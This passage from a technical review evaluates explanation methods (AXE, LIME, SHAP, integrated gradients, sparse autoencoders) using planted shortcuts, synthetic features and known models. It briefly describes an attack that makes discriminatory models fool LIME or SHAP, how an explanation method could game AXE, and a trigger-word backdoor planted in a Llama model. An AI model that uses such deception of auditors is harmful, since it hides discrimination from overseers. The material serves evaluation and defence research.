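2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case, using that case's own explanation, and report how often the prediction is right.

For example, suppose a model predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive and ignores the second. The data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For a case at (2, 2), an explanation that names the first feature scores close to 1, because nearly all the neighbours it leads to have a predicted label of 1. An explanation that names the second feature scores about 0.5, because its neighbours are an even mixture of the two predicted labels.

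The prediction gap can't distinguish these two explanations if the noise is small, because the case lies two units from the point where the prediction changes, so small changes to either feature have no effect. Larger noise would reveal the difference but could produce inputs unlike any in the data. AXE avoids such inputs by using only real cases.

Rawal and colleagues make a broader criticism of measures that alter inputs. Suppose a measure uses the attributions as the weights of a linear function and checks how well this function predicts the model's outputs for altered inputs near a case. The explanation that minimizes the error must score best. With random noise and squared errors, this explanation is LIME's. It becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks, and SHAP's with another choice of altered inputs. Rawal and colleagues go too far in treating the prediction gap as almost the same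 as this measure, because the prediction gap contains no linear function. It shares LIME's choice of nearby inputs.

Their most striking result concerns models built to deceive. These models discriminate by race or sex on real cases, but an earlier attack had altered them so that LIME or SHAP would report an innocuous feature as the most important. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that named the protected feature, the innocuous one or some other feature, and checked which ones each measure preferred. They ran ten comparisons across three datasets on lending and crime:

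| Measure | Comparisons in which the true explanation scored higher than the false ones |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| Prediction gap, important features | 7 of 10 |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | 3 of 10 |

On one model trained on German Credit, AXE scored the true explanation 1.000, the false one 0.680 and explanations naming other features 0.617. The results here may overstate how well the prediction gap works. On one COMPAS model, it passed because the protected feature scored higher (0.006) than the innocuous feature (0), even though other features scored 0.067.

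These results show that AXE can detect this particular attack. They don't show that it measures faithfulness, and there are several objections.

AXE doesn't distinguish between a feature the model uses and one that merely predicts the model's output. If a model uses the Celsius column, an explanation that names the Fahrenheit column scores just as well. This matters for the problem Rawal and colleagues want to solve. In their experiments, the innocuous features predicted the model's output poorly, with scores between 0.68 and 0.77. But a lender whose model used race could name an applicant's neighbourhood in its explanations instead. If neighbourhood and race were closely related in the data, AXE would give the false explanation almost the same score as the true one.

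The opposite error is also possible, because a model can use a feature that predicts nothing on its own. In the earlier suppressor example, a model subtracts x₂ from x₁ to cancel the noise they share. With n = 1 and many neighbours, naming x₁ would score about 84% and naming x₂ about 50%, although the model gives both features weights of the same size. Each feature in an XOR rule would also score about 50%. Increasing n to 2 fixes both cases, but then the evaluator has to choose n or average over values of n that include 1.

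AXE scores also need to be compared with a chance level, which depends on the model's predictions. If a model predicts "approve" for 90% of applicants, neighbours chosen on an irrelevant feature will usually have that prediction too, so a useless explanation can score 90% or more. Scores for a single case can be very coarse. For one patient whom a network classified as diabetic, Rawal and colleagues report scores of 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient, and conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful. With k = 5, each neighbour changes the score by 0.2, so SHAP and LIME differ by two neighbours.

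The procedure as printed doesn't exclude a case from its own neighbours. With k = 1, each case would be its own nearest neighbour and every explanation would get a perfect score, so an evaluator has to leave the case out of the search.

Finally, AXE is open to the kind of search that Zhou and Shah describe, because the explanation method has access to everything AXE needs. Suppose half of a model's predictions are positive and the data include 20 independent features that the model ignores. For any given case, the nearest neighbour on each of these features has about a 50% chance of having the same prediction, so the chance that at least one of the 20 neighbours does is more than 99.999%. A method could therefore score almost 100% with k = 1 by picking a suitable feature for each case from the 20 that the model ignores.

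## Do results on small, known models carry over to large neural networks?

A logistic regression can be understood without LIME, so a critic can accept the scores from readable models like this and still doubt that they apply to a network with billions of weights. Such a network combines features in far more ways than a regression limited to ten words, so a method that works on the regression may fail on the network.

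Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) argue in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* that if a method does badly on a simple model, nobody should expect it to do well on a complicated one. Tests on simple models could then rule methods out, even if they can't show that a method works on complicated models. This is a sensible default, but it has exceptions. A method can fail because of something peculiar to the simple model, as integrated gradients did on the hand-built cancellation network. Carmichael and Scheirer's own results also include a method that did much better on neural networks than on simpler models.

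### Two thousand random formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer wrote a program that builds formulas at random and treats each one as a model to explain. Every formula is a sum of separate contributions:

F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_m

Each contribution depends on one, two or three features, and a contribution that depends on more than one is an interaction. The evaluator can read the exact size of every contribution from the formula, so the reference scores describe the model itself. The study used 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features each, and up to 95% of a formula's features did not affect its output. The data consisted of independent random values between −1 and 1.

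Besides LIME and the regression form of SHAP, the study tested three methods. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features. MAPLE fits a linear model to the cases that a random forest treats as similar to the case being explained. PDP averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature at a fixed value.

These methods score each feature separately, but an interaction such as x₁x₂ makes a single contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group features that share an interaction and compare only the sum of their scores with the group's contribution. Suppose F = x₁x₂ + x₃, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8. The interaction contributes 0.4, so a method passes for this group if its scores for x₁ and x₂ sum to 0.4, whether they are 0.3 and 0.1 or 5 and −4.6.

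The comparison becomes less demanding as interactions between features increase. If they link every feature to every other, the test can check only the total, so any scores that add up to the output pass. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that this would make the test pointless for most deep networks. They report a second figure that shows how coarse the grouping was, but the test still can't be extended to the networks people most want explained.

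Even with this lenient comparison, every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP stayed closest to the reference. The relative ranking of LIME and MAPLE depended on whether the study measured cosine or Euclidean distance.

Some methods often produced no explanation. SHAP explained 91% of the models, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. One of the formulas contains log(x₁x₄), which is undefined when the two features have opposite signs, and a method that alters the inputs can easily produce values for which such a formula is undefined. MAPLE and SHAPR also ran out of time or memory. The averages for different methods therefore cover different sets of models. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features rose because the larger models it could explain were the simpler ones.

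Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models on real data. Generalized additive models (GAMs) add up smooth curves, and the neural networks in this experiment add up the outputs of several small networks, so both have known contributions. The data covered house prices (Boston), criminal records (COMPAS), home-loan applications (FICO) and images of handwritten digits reduced to 12 × 10 pixels (MNIST). The table gives the average cosine distance from the reference, so lower is better:

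| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
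| MNIST, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP ranks first in every row, but the reference favors it. The Shapley values of the features in a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would match the reference perfectly, with or without interactions. SHAP's errors must therefore come from approximation, such as using a limited sample of cases to replace absent features.

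LIME has the opposite problem, because the study can mark LIME down even when it describes the model's local behaviour correctly. The study multiplies LIME's slope for a feature by the feature's value and discards the constant term. If a feature contributes x² and x = 0.5, its true contribution is 0.25. The tangent at that point has a slope of 1, so the study's calculation gives 0.5.

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the methods eventually fail. This is true of the software as people run it, and explaining a larger model would require even rougher approximations. But the failures don't show that Shapley values are in principle unable to handle interactions.

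The results also give early evidence that rankings may not carry over. On the Boston data, LIME was the worst of the five methods on the GAM but the second best on the network. On the three datasets that had both kinds of model, LIME's error was roughly 4 to 13 times smaller on the network than on the GAM. Someone who used the GAMs to choose between LIME and PDP for the FICO network would have picked PDP, but its error on that network was four times LIME's.

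### Word shortcuts in language models

Additive networks are unusual, but Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested explanations of two ordinary text classifiers. They planted shortcuts, simple clues that give away the label. One classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. The other was BERT, a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models.

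They inserted invented tokens, here called A, B and C, that appeared nowhere in the original texts. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** A means label 0 and B means label 1.
- **Token in context:** A and B have these meanings only if C is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** A followed by B means label 0, and B followed by A means label 1.

The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone reliably predicted the label.

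Two checks showed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. This follows the logic of label reassignment, but the classifiers also lost on average no more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered texts.

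For each test text, Bastings and colleagues took as many top-ranked tokens as the shortcut contained and measured precision, which equals recall in this design. They used film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table averages their results over the three datasets:

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
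|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Here, integrated gradients uses a placeholder for an unknown or hidden word as the baseline, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

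The ranking of explanation methods changes drastically between networks. On ordered pairs, gradient × input is the best method for the LSTM and the worst for BERT, while the plain gradient goes from worst to best. Of the six possible pairs of methods, only one keeps its order (LIME ahead of integrated gradients), which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.67. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the reversal is too large and consistent across datasets to plausibly be chance. They suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip layers, may make its gradients less noisy.

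Results also depend on the kind of shortcut. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut in all three datasets. When the shortcut was a token in context, the method's precision on full film reviews was 0.35, which tests on single tokens alone would not have revealed.

Small choices in how to run a method can matter as much as the choice of method. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for one token is also a list, which the user has to reduce to a single score. Using the gradient's vector length as the score gave a precision of at least 0.87 on BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Using the average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel, gave between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients on BERT, the best baseline varied with the data. When the shortcut was a single token, the placeholder for a hidden word scored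 0.99 on full reviews, compared with 0.28 for the token that pads short texts to a fixed length. On short sentences, the padding token scored higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.71.

The checks for two-token shortcuts do not establish that a classifier uses both tokens. Every text in the altered test set contains both, so a classifier that told A from B and ignored C would also reach 100% accuracy on texts with a token in context. An explanation that named only A or B would then be correct but score 0.5, which is about what the gradient scored on the LSTM. On the Wikipedia comments, however, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had a precision of 0.95. This method gives no attribution to a token that the network ignores, so the LSTM must have been responding to C as well, and the gradient missed it.

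Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural shortcut and a different transformer, GPT-2. They replaced actors' names in excerpts from film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. These names occurred in just 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the "bad" actor into positive test reviews lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3%, and inserting the "good" actor into negative ones lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%.

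The rest of each review was still informative, so the name may not have decided every prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested only whether a method scores the planted name higher than a random name in the same position. A method can pass this test even if both names rank below dozens of other words, so the results aren't directly comparable with a precision score.

Eshuijs and colleagues also searched GPT-2 for the parts that processed the names. Most of the effect on the label came from a few attention heads, units that move information from one word's position to another. Switching these heads off reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6. They then built a new explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution, which traces such heads' contributions back to individual words.

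The new method and LIME separated planted names from random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold, and it ran the network once per review instead of 3,000 times. But its designers developed it by studying how GPT-2 handled these same names, and they caution that it may not work for other shortcuts. For example, when a network gathers the meaning of a sentence at the final full stop, the method could highlight the full stop.

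LIME did better than integrated gradients on both BERT and GPT-2, which is modest evidence that the ranking of these two methods holds across models. Integrated gradients also did poorly on the billion-parameter Llama model that Lee and colleagues trained to respond to a trigger word. The GPT-2 comparison left out the plain gradient, which was the best method on BERT, so it can't show whether that method would also have been best on GPT-2.

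### Recovering features inside the network

Evaluators can run the same kind of test on the inside of a network. The items to recover are then either directions in the network's activations (the lists of numbers it computes between input and output) or components such as attention heads. A direction might represent "this text is in French". Researchers also call these directions features, so the term "internal feature" is used here to distinguish them from the words and pixels of the input.

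A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns both the dictionary and a set of detectors, called latents, that select the directions. Training favors accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and researchers hope that each latent will come to represent one internal feature.

Nobody has a complete list of the internal features of a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activations from a known dictionary of 16,384 random directions. The space has only 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, as researchers believe features do in real networks. On average, 34 directions are active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

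Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on this data. They treated each latent as a yes-or-no detector for the internal feature it matched best, then averaged the F1 scores. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activations from smaller subsets of their latents, scored highest, at about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately.

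An average over latents doesn't penalize an autoencoder for features that no latent represents. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents, each representing one feature, could cover at most a quarter of the dictionary. Several latents may also match the same feature, so the benchmark separately reports how many different features the latents cover.

Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of feature recovery. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between directions, reconstruction improved further and recovery worsened. The autoencoders appear to have used accidental overlaps instead of finding the directions that produced the data.

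A second synthetic test gave much worse results for some of the same designs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings.

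Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the closest latent to every true feature, so missed features lower the score. Its data also have 32 features per dimension, compared with 21 in the larger benchmark. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows theoretically that autoencoders generally can't recover every feature unless the true features are extremely sparse, with very few active at once. Since conclusions about the same type of autoencoder can change from one artificial dataset to another, neither dataset can safely substitute for a language model.

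### From artificial activations to real transformers

Two earlier projects, Tracr and InterpBench, supply transformers built or trained to follow a known algorithm, whereas artificial activations don't belong to any network that performs a task. Evaluators usually test whether a method can recover a circuit, the set of components that carry out the task. If two attention heads carry out the task and a method selects one of them plus three irrelevant heads, its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 0.25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench is useful for testing circuit recovery but isn't directly applicable to sparse autoencoders.

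These transformers serve the same purpose in tests of internal components as networks with weights set by hand. Results on them may also fail to carry over to large networks, because a transformer that learns from ordinary text may spread the same computation over many more components.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) instead used features learned with supervision as the reference. The evaluator decides which properties of a text should matter, labels examples and finds the direction that corresponds to each property. An autoencoder trained without the labels should then recover similar directions. The supervised features are proxy labels, so mistakes in them affect the scores.

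Supervised regressions scored 0.974 on the synthetic benchmark, which gives some idea of how good such a reference could be. Supervision can therefore identify internal features accurately when the labels correspond to them, but in a real model the labels may not. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the example of the concept "the letter L", which a model might represent as two internal features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Suppose both forms are equally common and an autoencoder has a perfect latent for each. Scored against the single label "the letter L", either latent would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, even though the autoencoder describes the model more accurately than the label does.

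Evaluators can also change an internal feature and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, using steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction. It compared the steering effects with SHAP attributions computed from a linear model and from a small neural network. SHAP's rank correlation with the size of the steering effects was 0.256 for the linear model and 0.279 for the network, both clearly above zero but low.

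In the linear case, SHAP did not recover the direction of the effect, with a correlation of −0.054 compared with 0.410 for the linear model's own weights. This may be partly due to how SHAP values are calculated. In a linear model, the sign of a feature's SHAP value depends on whether the feature is above or below its average, whereas the sign of its weight stays the same. If the study averaged signed SHAP values over many texts, they would largely cancel out.

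The attributions also appear to describe the added linear model and small network, while steering measures the language model's response. The blame problem therefore arises inside the network too, because a low correlation could mean either that SHAP is wrong or that the added models rely on different features from the language model.

### What would show that results carry over

A direct test would keep the planted feature, explanation methods and scoring the same while changing only the network, from one small enough to understand to the largest the evaluator can run. If the methods ranked in the same order at every size, an evaluator would have a reason to choose between them using small models. The result would be more convincing if the evaluator predicted the ranking for the largest network before running the test, because nobody could then select a favourable comparison afterwards.

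The scores themselves would also have to carry over. Suppose three methods have recalls of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on a small network and 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10 on a large one, where chance is 0.10. The ranking is the same on both networks, but none of the methods is useful on the large one. A test of this would also need several kinds of planted feature, because the LSTM results changed so much between single tokens and tokens in context.

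None of the studies described here meets these conditions. Bastings and colleagues came close by testing LSTMs and BERT with the same data and shortcuts, and the order of methods mostly reversed between the two. But LSTMs and BERT differ in architecture, so the result doesn't show what happens when one architecture grows. In Carmichael and Scheirer's study, SHAP stayed first while the methods below it changed places. Lee and colleagues found the same order of methods on two versions of a Llama model, but both were the same size.

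Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do claim that performance on their artificial data transfers to autoencoders trained on real language models. They point to five patterns that appear in both settings:

- Matryoshka autoencoders have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders have poor latents despite excellent reconstruction.
- Two other common types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform almost equally well.
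- Autoencoders identify concepts less accurately than supervised regressions do.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.

The first three patterns amount to a partly stable ranking, which held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, hierarchy and other properties of the artificial data. This is the best evidence of transfer among these studies. But researchers already knew the patterns from language models, so the benchmark reproduced them rather than predicting them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also concede that they can't know how to set these properties realistically, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

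The comparison also depends on how well researchers can measure autoencoders on a real model, where they don't know the right answers. Chanin examined six measures in the standard benchmark, SAEBench, and found two unfit for use. Scores on both could fall as an autoencoder trained, implying that an untrained one was better. One of the two, Spurious Correlation Removal, was negatively correlated with true quality on artificial data at some settings.

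The other measures agreed only when the differences between autoencoders were large. The average rank correlation between informative measures was 0.44 for four autoencoders of very different designs, but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. On several measures, a different autoencoder scored best with each of three random training seeds. The broad contrasts between types that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on may therefore be real, but current measures could hardly confirm that a small improvement on artificial data carries over to a language model.

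Planted features can extend the test to much larger models, because an evaluator can train a model of any size to respond to a trigger. However, evaluators can't plant everything a model learns. Researchers could show that a method's ranking and recall hold steady from small networks to large ones with planted features, but they would still have to infer that the result applies to features a large model has learned by itself.
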